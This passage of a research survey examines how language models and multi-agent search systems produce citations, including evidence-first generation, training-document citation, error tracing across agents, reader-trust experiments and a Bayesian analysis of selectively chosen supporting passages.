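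The model fine-tuned on these examples scored 65.7 for citations, which rose to 71.5 after SelfCite's preference training and best-of-ten selection. A model can learn to cite fairly well without human labels or a stronger model to imitate. However, the fine-tuning lowered answer correctness from 71.7 to 64.6, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to the training set lacking general instruction data.

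### Selecting evidence before writing

In SelfCite, as in GopherCite, the model finishes a statement before it chooses the evidence. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed this order. Their method has three steps:

1. The model copies out passages from the documents that are relevant to the question or important enough for a summary.
2. It sorts these passages into groups, one for each sentence it will write.
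3. It writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group, and the group becomes the citation.

For a question $q$ and documents $c$, this corresponds to

$$P(\text{evidence}, \text{sentence}\mid q,c) = P(\text{evidence}\mid q,c)\;P(\text{sentence}\mid \text{evidence},q,c)$$

Choosing the evidence first helps because the model can't search for a passage that fits a sentence it hasn't written yet. The selected passages are also in the model's input when it writes the sentence, so they can affect it.

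Human raters compared the method with ALCE's prompt, which has the model cite whole documents as it writes. Both used Google's Gemini model. The raters saw a version of the method that combined planning and writing in a single response.

| | Evidence first | ALCE prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: sentences fully supported | 94.4% | 87.6% |
| Questions: time to check an answer | 35 seconds | 59 seconds |
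| Summaries: sentences fully supported | 79.9% | 89.3% |
| Summaries: time to check a summary | 22 seconds | 47 seconds |

On questions, the cited text averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with more than 2,000 for the ALCE prompt. Short citations are faster to check, but they are more likely than a whole document to omit a detail in the sentence they support. This may explain the lower score on summaries.

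With this method, the model can still draw on text outside its selected passages, because in the writing step it receives them as marked text inside their documents. Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that the raters had judged unsupported. About 42% were partly supported, and the details missing from the selected passage often appeared in the same source sentence or the one next to it. The model probably took these details from parts of the documents it hadn't cited.

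Choosing evidence first doesn't stop the model from using its memory either. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany may select the sentence about Berlin because it agrees with that knowledge. The model can also add a remembered detail to a sentence that otherwise follows the evidence. Removing the surrounding text from the last step would stop the model from borrowing from nearby sentences, but the model could still use its parametric memory.

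The separate steps do make it easier to test whether the model is answering from memory. An experimenter could change "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the selected passage and in the surrounding text, then run only the writing step. If the model still wrote "Berlin", it must not have used the passage it had selected.

The order of the steps doesn't ensure support by itself. Slobodkin and colleagues also fine-tuned PRIMERA, a model with 447 million parameters, to do the same three steps. According to the entailment model TRUE, the selected evidence supported only 53% of the sentences in PRIMERA's answers to questions and 64% of those in its summaries.

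### Citing during or after writing

Saxena and colleagues found that citing after writing did better than citing during writing, but they compared the most elaborate method of each kind, so the result could reflect other differences between the methods as well as timing. Their results for simple retrieval systems are a fairer test of timing, because both systems used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and similar retrieval. The figures are percentages.

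| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

Correctness here combines the precision and recall of the citations, and coverage is the share of reference citations that appear in the response. Citing afterwards gave better coverage on all four datasets, but citing during writing gave better correctness on three of them. The coverage figures are hard to interpret because Saxena and colleagues define coverage and recall almost identically but report very different numbers. For example, citing afterwards on ALCE had a recall of 27.7% and a coverage of 62.0%.

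Two library experts also checked 100 examples for each combination of method and dataset. They found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of responses when citations were added afterwards and 69% when they were written during generation. Citations were invented or came from outside the reference set in 37% and 41% of cases, respectively. These figures are averages over all the methods, including some that used no retrieval, so they don't isolate the effect of timing.

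One result also conflicts with the paper's conclusion that retrieval contributes most to citation quality. On ALCE, a simple prompt for adding citations after answering scored 88.1% for correctness without retrieval and 34.0% with it. Saxena and colleagues don't explain the difference.

These numbers don't show which approach better reflects where a statement came from. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added after the answer is written as unfaithful by design. Their objection applies to a program that matches text. It applies less to SelfCite, which replaces the citations after the answer is complete but chooses them by their effect on the model's probabilities. The criterion for choosing citations may therefore matter more than the timing.

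### Naming the training documents

For a statement that came from memory, an accurate citation would name a training document. In *CitePretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer without being given any passages and to cite training documents by title.

A simple approach is to continue training the model on documents with their titles at the end. The model then learns to connect a title with the document's exact text, but often can't cite the document for a fact stated in different words. Huang and colleagues therefore also generated questions about the contents of a named document, which teach the model to recall facts from a title, and answers that combine several documents and cite their titles, which teach it to recall titles from facts. The added text was about seven times as long as the original documents. When the model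 cites, a program restricts it to titles in the collection, much as GopherCite's program restricted its quotes.

| Dataset | Citation precision, titles only | Citation precision, full method |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA (Wikipedia) | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| ELI5 (web pages) | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| SciQAG (scientific papers) | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| RepliQA (fictional documents) | 2.4 | 24.4 |

These results are for the 7-billion-parameter model. The improvement is large, but most of the citations are still wrong. On Wikipedia questions, a model with no additional training on the documents already scored 20.0, partly because Wikipedia titles are often names that a model can guess from its answer. Huang and colleagues checked for such guessing on RepliQA, using models trained only on its documents. Precision was 55.9% when the correct title closely resembled the question and answer, and still 40.0% when hundreds of other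 titles resembled them more closely. The models had therefore learned real links between facts and documents.

Whether these citations correctly identify where the model learned a fact depends on the dataset. Huang and colleagues score a citation by whether the document supports the claim or matches the reference document, and neither measures the document's influence on the model. The fictional documents in RepliQA come closest to testing where the model learned a fact. Their facts were invented after the model's original training, so a model that recalls one must have learned it from that document or from the training text made from it. A fact on Wikipedia may appear in thousands of other training documents, so the model can cite an article that contains the fact but may have learned it elsewhere.

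A system could cite passages for what it read and training documents for what it remembered. Huang and colleagues built systems that can cite both, and these generally performed best across good and poor search results. But in these systems, the model relies on the retrieved passages if it judges that they contain enough information to answer. If they do and the model also knows the answer, it may cite a passage for a statement that came from memory.

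## Search agents: citations to pages the writing model may not have read

GopherCite and Command R+ had retrieved text in their context when they wrote their answers. A research agent, which searches the web over many steps and writes a long report, often divides this work among several models. The model that writes the report may have received only other models' summaries of the pages it cites.

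### How a research agent produces a citation

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes two basic tools that a research agent needs. A search tool returns titles, web addresses and short snippets, and a fetch tool returns the text of a page. After a search, the agent has addresses it could cite even if it never opens the pages.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the system behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent makes a plan and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these into a report. A separate CitationAgent then uses the report and the documents to decide where the citations go. Anthropic says that this step "ensures all claims are properly attributed to their sources". Wallat and colleagues' objection to citing afterwards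 applies here. Anthropic evaluated whether cited sources matched the claims, which is a test of support, but the post gives no score.

Nvidia's AI-Q, an open-source system, passes citations along with the text:

1. A search service returns extracts from up to three pages, plus an AI-written answer that summarises them.
2. A researcher model, Nemotron Nano 30B, writes a note from this material and cites the pages' addresses.
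3. An orchestrator model, GPT-5.2, writes the report from the researchers' notes and copies the addresses.

The orchestrator can also request a list of the titles and addresses of pages the researchers found, so it could cite a page without having received its text.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced several errors through AI-Q. In one case, the search service's summary included a claim that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with civilian users, but none of the pages it summarised contained that commitment. The researcher agent repeated the claim in its note and cited the addresses of real articles about the office. The orchestrator then summarised the note accurately and kept the citations. In another case, a researcher agent took figures on pension funds' infrastructure investments from several documents but cited only an OECD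 report that didn't support them, and the figures reached the final report with that citation.

These errors differ from post-rationalisation because the orchestrator took its claim from the note and passed on the note's sources correctly. The mismatch between the claim and the cited pages was already in the note.

### Locating the error

Most evaluations check only the two ends of this chain. The method in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), for example, extracts each claim and its citation from a finished report and fetches the cited page to compare them. That can reveal an unsupported claim but not which model introduced it. Hirsch and colleagues instead compared each agent's output with that agent's own inputs, which they recovered from the system's logs. For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) works through four questions and stops at the first "no":

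1. Do the inputs fully support the sentence? If not, it is a hallucination.
2. Do the inputs that have citations support it by themselves? If not, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, it is an uncited output.
4. Do the inputs whose citations the sentence carries support it? If not, its citations are insufficient.

The test treats the inputs as correct, so errors already in them don't count against an agent. Human annotators classified 50 AI-Q sentences in the same way, and the judge's label matched their final decision for 76% of them (kappa 0.62).

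Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to the three open-source systems that ranked highest on a research benchmark in May 2026. For each of 20 questions, they sampled up to ten sentences per system. The table gives the percentage of sampled outputs with an error.

| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: extracts copied from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | not tested |
| Search: AI summary | 62.0 (several pages) | 0.9 (one page) | 14.9 (one page) |
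| Planner | 22.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter, which writes the first draft | none | 61.6 | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Models made few errors when they summarised one page and many when they combined several. The orchestrators' error rates aren't directly comparable, because MS-Agent's orchestrator only edits the reporter's draft. The systems also use different models, with versions of GPT-5 in MS-Agent and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b at every stage of TrajectoryKit.

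#### Errors that reach the report

Hirsch and colleagues found citation recall of 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Because an agent's mistakes matter to the reader only if they reach the final report, they traced errors backwards from the report sentences that the citations failed to support. They attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher. In MS-Agent, they attributed 52.6% to the orchestrator and the rest to the reporter. In TrajectoryKit, they attributed all of the errors to the orchestrator.

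The tracing rule probably inflates the orchestrator's share of the errors, because it starts at the final report and stops at the first agent whose step fails the test. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the rule attributes the error to the orchestrator. Such cases could be common, since 70.8% of the researcher's sampled sentences contained errors.

The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the codes of its internal notes, which a reader can't open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often invented a statistic and cited a source for it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect the weaker model explains this, but they did not test the same system with different models.

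#### Evidence of memory in the logs

Because the logs contain everything the orchestrator received, this method can provide evidence of where a claim came from, which comparing the sentence with the cited page can't. In one example, AI-Q's orchestrator cited a study of Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food safety. Two parts of its sentence had no support in the material it had received, yet the cited page discussed some of the same points. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model was already familiar with the subject. If so, the model added details from memory and the citation happened to support some of them, which is post-rationalisation.

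Hallucinations made up 31% of the errors in the orchestrator's sampled sentences, or about one in ten of all the sentences sampled. Some may have come from memory, but others could be misreadings or inventions. Hirsch and colleagues don't report how many the cited page would have supported.

### Two changes to AI-Q

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. In the first, they replaced the researchers' notes given to the orchestrator with raw extracts from the pages those notes cited. In the second, they kept the notes and added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

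| Version | Report quality | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 52.6 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Raw extracts instead of notes | 52.4 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Instruction against uncited information | 52.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without lowering the quality of the reports. But the gain is only slightly larger than the standard errors (the figures after "±"), so it could be due to chance. Since every version answered the same questions, a paired comparison might give a clearer result, but Hirsch and colleagues don't report one.

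The instruction mainly corrected missing citations. Uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, while hallucinations rose from 30% to 40%. The model may not have invented more, since the total number of errors probably fell. Still, these results suggest that telling a model to use only cited information does little to stop it from adding claims of its own.

With raw extracts, the orchestrator receives some of the page's own words, so a citation can point to text the writing model had in its context. The orchestrator still depends on the researcher to choose the pages and on the search service to choose the extracts.

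Support for cited claims also varies with how much of each source the model receives. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a laptop, write cited briefs on 63 research topics. When the model received 400 characters of each retrieved source, the cited sources supported 45% of the claims they were cited for. With 1,500 characters, this rose to 58%. Chaganti calls this faithfulness, but the entailment model used for scoring measured support.

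Longer extracts also helped when Chaganti supplied the papers that experts had cited on each topic. The share of supported claims rose from 37% to 58% as the extracts grew. With 400-character extracts, the model had received only a few sentences of each paper it cited. But even with the longest extracts, 42% of claims were unsupported, so limited reading was only part of the problem.

### How presentation changes citations

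When a model receives the text of several pages, more than one may contain the same fact. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether the way pages are presented affects which one the model cites.

They had a GPT-5.4 agent search the web and answer 129 everyday questions. From its searches they selected 113 pairs of pages, one pair per question, in which both pages appeared to state the same required fact. A human reviewer confirmed this for 103 pairs. They chose one page in each pair as the target and had Grok 4.3 rewrite its text twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists. The two versions had to contain the same facts and be similar in length.

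Selvam and Ghosh then replayed the agent's original conversation with one version of the target in place. They put the target above or below its competitor in the search results and left everything else unchanged. GPT-5.4 wrote a new final answer for each of the four combinations of version and position, 452 in total.

| Change | Outcome for the target page | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
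| Headings and lists instead of prose | Citations per answer | +0.50 | 0.20 to 0.84 |
| Headings and lists instead of prose | Cited at least once | +4.5 points | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Above its competitor | Cited at least once | +7.9 points | 1.1 to 14.9 |
| Above its competitor, 56 other pairs | Cited at least once | 0.0 points | −5.4 to 5.4 |

The clearest effect was that structured text gained about half a citation per answer, while the competing page lost almost none and the total number of citations did not rise. It is uncertain whether structured text made a page more likely to be cited at all.

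In one pair, two US State Department pages warned that some countries require a passport to remain valid for six months after the trip. GPT-5.4 cited the competing page in all four runs. It never cited the target page in the two runs where that page's text was prose, but when the text was structured, it cited the page three times in one run and four times in the other.

The order of the results mattered much less than ordinary search data suggest. In the original searches, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared fifth. Search engines tend to put better pages first, which probably explains much of this gap. The 7.9-point effect of moving a page was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the second set of pairs.

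Layout alone may not explain the effect of structure, because the two versions also differed in wording. When Selvam and Ghosh kept every word of the prose and only put each sentence on its own line as a list item, the target's chance of being cited rose by 6.7 points. But in a subset of 30 cases that they ran twice, it fell by 5 points on average. When they replayed an earlier set of conversations with Grok 4.3, structured text made the target more likely to be cited at all, but this is weak support because more than half of Grok's first answers broke the required citation format.

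#### Citation credit and use

Selvam and Ghosh repeated 120 of their runs with nothing changed. In 15% of them, the target went from cited to uncited or the reverse, and in 38% the exact number of citations changed. The model sampled its words with some randomness, so it may have drawn on different pages each time, or drawn on the same pages and credited them differently. Either way, one answer's citations are a poor guide to which pages the model would use or credit if asked again. The planting test on Command R+ did not measure this kind of variation.

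The effect of structured text has the same two explanations. The structured page may have been easier for GPT-5.4 to use, or the model may have used both pages as before and cited the structured one more often. About half of the extra citations were for facts that the competing page also stated, and the answers included those facts about equally often whichever version the model received. This is consistent with a change in citation alone but doesn't prove it, because the model could have taken those facts from either page. Selvam and Ghosh therefore call their outcome visible credit and make no claim about which page the model relied on.

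### Pages visited but not cited

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared citations with search logs on a much larger scale, using 13,929 answers that commercial search models gave to real users' questions in March and April 2025. They defined each answer's attribution gap as the number of pages in its search log minus the number of pages it cited.

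| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no page in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Strauss and colleagues write in their abstract that Sonar visits about ten relevant pages per query and cites three to four, although the median in their table is five. For 58% of all Gemini's answers, the log contained pages but the answer cited none of them. These figures describe systems from early 2025, which are now old.

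Strauss and colleagues are mainly concerned with publishers, who lose credit and possibly income when a system uses their pages without citing them. They therefore treat every page in the log as relevant and consumed, assuming that the provider has already filtered out the rest. This makes the gap between logged and cited pages easy to count, but it doesn't test whether the model used each logged page.

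The logs may also be incomplete. GPT-4o appears to have almost no gap, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs omit pages the model read but didn't cite. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from its logs, which suggests either that OpenAI trimmed the logs or that the model recalled the addresses from training. A provider could eliminate the measured gap by logging only the cited pages.

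### What search logs can establish

Even a complete log shows only which pages a system found or opened. An uncited page may have been irrelevant, may have repeated a fact the agent had already found elsewhere, or may have shaped the answer. A cited page may have contributed nothing if it stated a fact the model already knew.

Logs are better at ruling sources out. If a complete log contains no search, the answer must have come from the model's memory or from what the user supplied. If the log also records what each agent received, as AI-Q's does, it can show that a detail in the report was missing from the writing model's inputs. A list of visited addresses can't show this, because the writing model may have received only a summary.

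Logs can also help detect a one-sided search, which is a larger version of GopherCite's problem with selective quotation. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that a well-cited report can reach a misleading conclusion if the search found an unrepresentative set of documents. It proposes a method that predicts which way the evidence in each available document points, then uses the logged probability that the agent would select each document to correct for its tendency to select some documents over others. On questions from medical reviews, the method's estimates of the overall direction of the evidence had 9.2% less error than a simple average of the documents read. The method can show that the agent read an unbalanced selection, but not how much any one document affected the report.

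An experimenter could measure a page's influence by adapting Selvam and Ghosh's replay method, deleting the page from the recorded conversation and having the model write the answer again. The versions with and without the page would each need several runs because the citations varied so much by chance. Another page with the same fact could still hide the deleted page's influence.

A replay would also miss any influence the page had on the search. An agent may take a name or technical term from an early page and use it in its next query, so the page affects what the agent reads later even if no sentence in the report comes from it. Rerunning the whole search without the page would capture this effect, but the agent might then find different pages for unrelated reasons.

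## Readers: what citations do to trust

Readers of a cited answer usually can't see the search log, and they can't rerun the model without a particular page, so they have to judge the answer from its text and citations. Experiments have measured how much citations affect readers' trust and how often readers open the sources.

### Trust in answers with random or broken citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants got links from a web search on the finished answer, while others got random links from searches on earlier participants' questions.

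| Citations | Mean trust | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, and four more made no detectable difference. Even the relevant citations came from a search run after ChatGPT had answered, so the study's design made every citation unfaithful by Wallat and colleagues' standard.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their evidence is weak. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.394 points and making them random lowered it by 0.268, which leaves a gain of about 0.13, small enough to be due to chance. The regression also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes its estimates look more precise than they are.

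The penalty for random citations is puzzling too. Participants saw only a number after the answer and had to hover over it to see the web address. They did this for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations, so they usually couldn't have known that a citation was random. To account for the whole penalty, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly 3 points. But checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, so part of the penalty probably reflects chance differences between the two groups.

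*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence from a much larger experiment. Li and Aral showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw the answers with reference links and others without. The links were either valid or invalid (for example, broken or invented). Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. When they analysed the questions separately, Li and Aral found a significant effect for only three of the nine (jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of police and policies against inflation).

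There is similar evidence from people using search models for their own purposes. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where users asked a question, received answers from two anonymous models and voted for the one they preferred. They collected about 12,000 votes and fitted a statistical model that predicts the vote from the differences between the two answers. The coefficient for the number of citations was positive (0.209), which means that users tended to prefer the answer with more citations.

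For about 800 of the conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported the claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 with user preference and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. These are correlations, and users also preferred longer answers (0.334), which have room for more citations of every kind, so some users may have been voting for thoroughness. But a developer who trained a model on these votes would probably reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

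### How often readers open the sources

Readers would notice many of the irrelevant sources if they opened them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tracked clicks in an experiment with 308 US adults. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) observed 12 students using nine chat systems.

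| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of answers; 42% of people at least once |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking a link | 25.8% of answers; 39% of people at least once |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Hovering or clicking | Below 25% on every system; on ChatGPT, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking |

The first row probably overstates how much people really checked, because hovering revealed only the page's address. The last row comes from a very small sample, but it's striking because Ouyang and Narechania had asked the students to evaluate each answer's accuracy, and most of the students' satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5.

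People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, only 11% of participants said they never verify a model's output, whereas 61% of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked a link. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since people can verify an answer without using its links and may take more care with questions that matter to them. People may also click more when they are being watched. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud as they worked, and the click rate was 63.8%.

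Some participants in the qualitative study said they check an answer only if it seems wrong or strange. People who do this will miss a plausible error with a citation attached. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to signal how factual a chatbot's answer is, concludes from earlier research that the way sources are presented significantly affects whether people verify them. Ding and colleagues' results fit this conclusion, since 59 of 101 people who saw five citations hovered over at least one, compared with 24 of 96 people who saw a single citation. Some of that difference may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers than over a single one.

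### What readers gain by checking

Kim and colleagues' experiment also tested whether sources help people reject wrong answers. Each participant answered eight difficult questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta gave them an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Half of Theta's answers came with three links to real and mostly accurate pages, and half included an explanation. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

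| Theta's answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Correct, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Still, more than two thirds accepted the wrong answer when accurate sources were one click away. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. It's also worrying that most of them still got the question wrong, perhaps because the links led to whole web pages and they didn't find the relevant line.

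Even experts who read the sources can make mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with help from CORA, a system that retrieves medical texts and cites them. Before giving a final answer, the physicians had to judge whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but whether they followed CORA depended heavily on how they judged its citations.

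| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the experiment didn't randomly assign support. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

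On average, it was still sensible to follow CORA when a citation seemed to support it. In the disagreements counted in the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases with apparent support and in 50 of 75 without it. A physician who reasoned well from the citations could therefore still reach the wrong answer.

### The argument that origin does not matter

None of these studies tested whether the model had used the sources it cited. On one view, readers have no need to know. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, argue that a citation should back up the model's answer so that people can verify it, even if the source wasn't the reason for the answer. The argument can be set out in three steps:

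1. The reader opens the cited passage and has grounds for thinking that its source is reliable.
2. The reader sees that the passage supports the claim.
3. The reader now has a good reason to believe the claim, and that reason doesn't depend on the model.

A post-rationalised citation can give a reader who checks it as much evidence as a faithful one. Suppose a librarian remembers the date of a battle and then fetches an encyclopedia that confirms it. A visitor who reads the entry has as good a reason to believe the date as if the librarian had looked it up first.

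This is a good argument for readers who complete the first two steps, at least when the source is authoritative enough to settle the question. But reading the passage doesn't confirm that the model used it or that no other passage contradicts it, and some readers care about that too.

Some of the benefits of citations that Shaier and colleagues list, such as crediting authors for copied text and making answers more explainable, depend on where the answer came from. A passage that merely agrees with the answer can't provide these benefits, because it may have contributed nothing to the answer.

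### Readers who do not check

A reader who never opens the source skips the first two steps of the argument and relies on the model instead. Some readers assume the model worked from the sources it cites. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants at least partly treated ChatGPT's responses as accounts of how it had reached its answers. One thought a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source".

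If the model took its answer from the cited source, the answer is about as reliable as the source, provided the model read it correctly, but an answer from memory is only as reliable as the model's memory. A citation does little to help readers tell which happened, because the larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they didn't.

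If an independent audit found that 95% of a system's citations supported its claims, a reader who never clicked on them would have some reason to trust the next one, wherever the claim came from. But this holds only while conditions stay the same. Suppose two models have identical track records, and then a medical guideline lowers the maximum dose of a drug. The model that reads the guideline will give the new dose, while the one that answers from memory may give the old dose and cite the new guideline for it.

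### Audits of how a model reached a decision

A citation's origin also matters to anyone who has to find out why a model made a decision. Suppose an insurer's model recommends refusing a claim for water damage and cites clause 12 of the policy, which excludes slow leaks. The clause applies, so the citation supports the recommendation.

The model may still have recommended refusal because of the customer's postcode and found clause 12 afterwards. In that case, customers in other postcodes may have received payments for the same kind of leak. An auditor who checks only whether clause 12 supports the decision will miss the discrimination. To find it, the auditor could change only the postcode and run the model several times.

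Wallat and colleagues raise a similar concern about legal search and medical question answering, where they say a model's biases can affect its answers. A citation that supports the decision may even hinder an auditor, because it makes a biased decision look as if it followed the rules.

### Readers who treat a passage as independent confirmation

A reader may also treat the passage as independent confirmation of the model's claim. How much it confirms the claim depends on how the model found the passage.

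Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a claim is 50% likely to be true. Each relevant passage agrees with the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the reader picks one passage in advance and it turns out to agree, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{agrees}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8 + 0.5\times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Now suppose the model has ten independent passages and will cite one that agrees if there is one. When the reader sees the citation, all they learn is that at least one of the ten agrees. If the claim is true, this is almost certain, with probability $1-0.2^{10}$. If the claim is false, it is still likely, with probability $1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.893$. The reader's belief should therefore be

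$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{at least one agrees}) = \frac{1-0.2^{10}}{(1-0.2^{10})+(1-0.8^{10})} \approx 0.53$$

The same passage raises the reader's belief to 80% in the first case but only 53% in the second.

| Passages available to the model | Chance that at least one agrees if the claim is false | Belief after seeing one that agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
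| 10 | 89% | 53% |

Selection does less damage when passages are unlikely to agree with a false claim by chance. Few pages will give the same wrong date for a battle, for example. If only 1 passage in 100 would agree with a false claim, a passage selected from ten still raises belief to 91%, compared with 99% for one picked in advance. Selection is therefore a bigger problem for contested questions, such as whether a herbal extract shortens colds, than for names and dates. It is also a smaller problem when the passages are copies of one another. If all ten repeat one original, choosing among them makes no difference, and belief goes back up to 80%.

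The reader also has the model's own answer as evidence. Suppose that, like a passage, the model would assert the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. A reader who treats the answer and the passage as independent evidence will be 94% confident in the claim. But if the model answered from memory and then selected a supporting passage from ten, the figure should be about 82%. If it took the claim from a single passage picked in advance, the citation is faithful but doesn't independently confirm the answer, so the figure should be 80%.

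Faithfulness also does not prevent selection. Even if every candidate answer GopherCite wrote had been faithful to its page, the reader would have seen only the one with the highest score.

The reader would learn far more from knowing how many of the ten passages agree. Each passage that agrees multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, and each one that doesn't divides them by four. If five agree, the reader's belief stays at 50%. If six agree, it rises to 94%, and if four agree, it falls to 6%.

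### What each reader can conclude

| Reader | Reasonable conclusion from the citation | Check that would justify more |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't open the source | The answer is about as likely to be right as the system's other answers to similar questions | Open the source and read the passage |
| Finds that the passage supports the claim | The claim has at least one source, and deserves about as much trust as that source if nothing else contradicts it | Find out whether the source is reliable and up to date, and read the text around the passage |
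| Wants independent confirmation | Very little, if the model had many passages to choose from | Count how many of the retrieved passages agree, then search for evidence against the claim |
| Audits a decision | The decision can be justified, which doesn't show how the model reached it | Change the cited passage and other possible influences, and run the model again |

Reading a passage is still a better way to check whether it supports a claim than asking a model to explain it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking data that an AI system had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages and explanations written by a language model. The explanations let people work quickly but made them less likely to notice errors. Automatic entailment checks could save readers some work, but the ones Abbas and colleagues tried were unreliable when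 dates or numbers had been altered.
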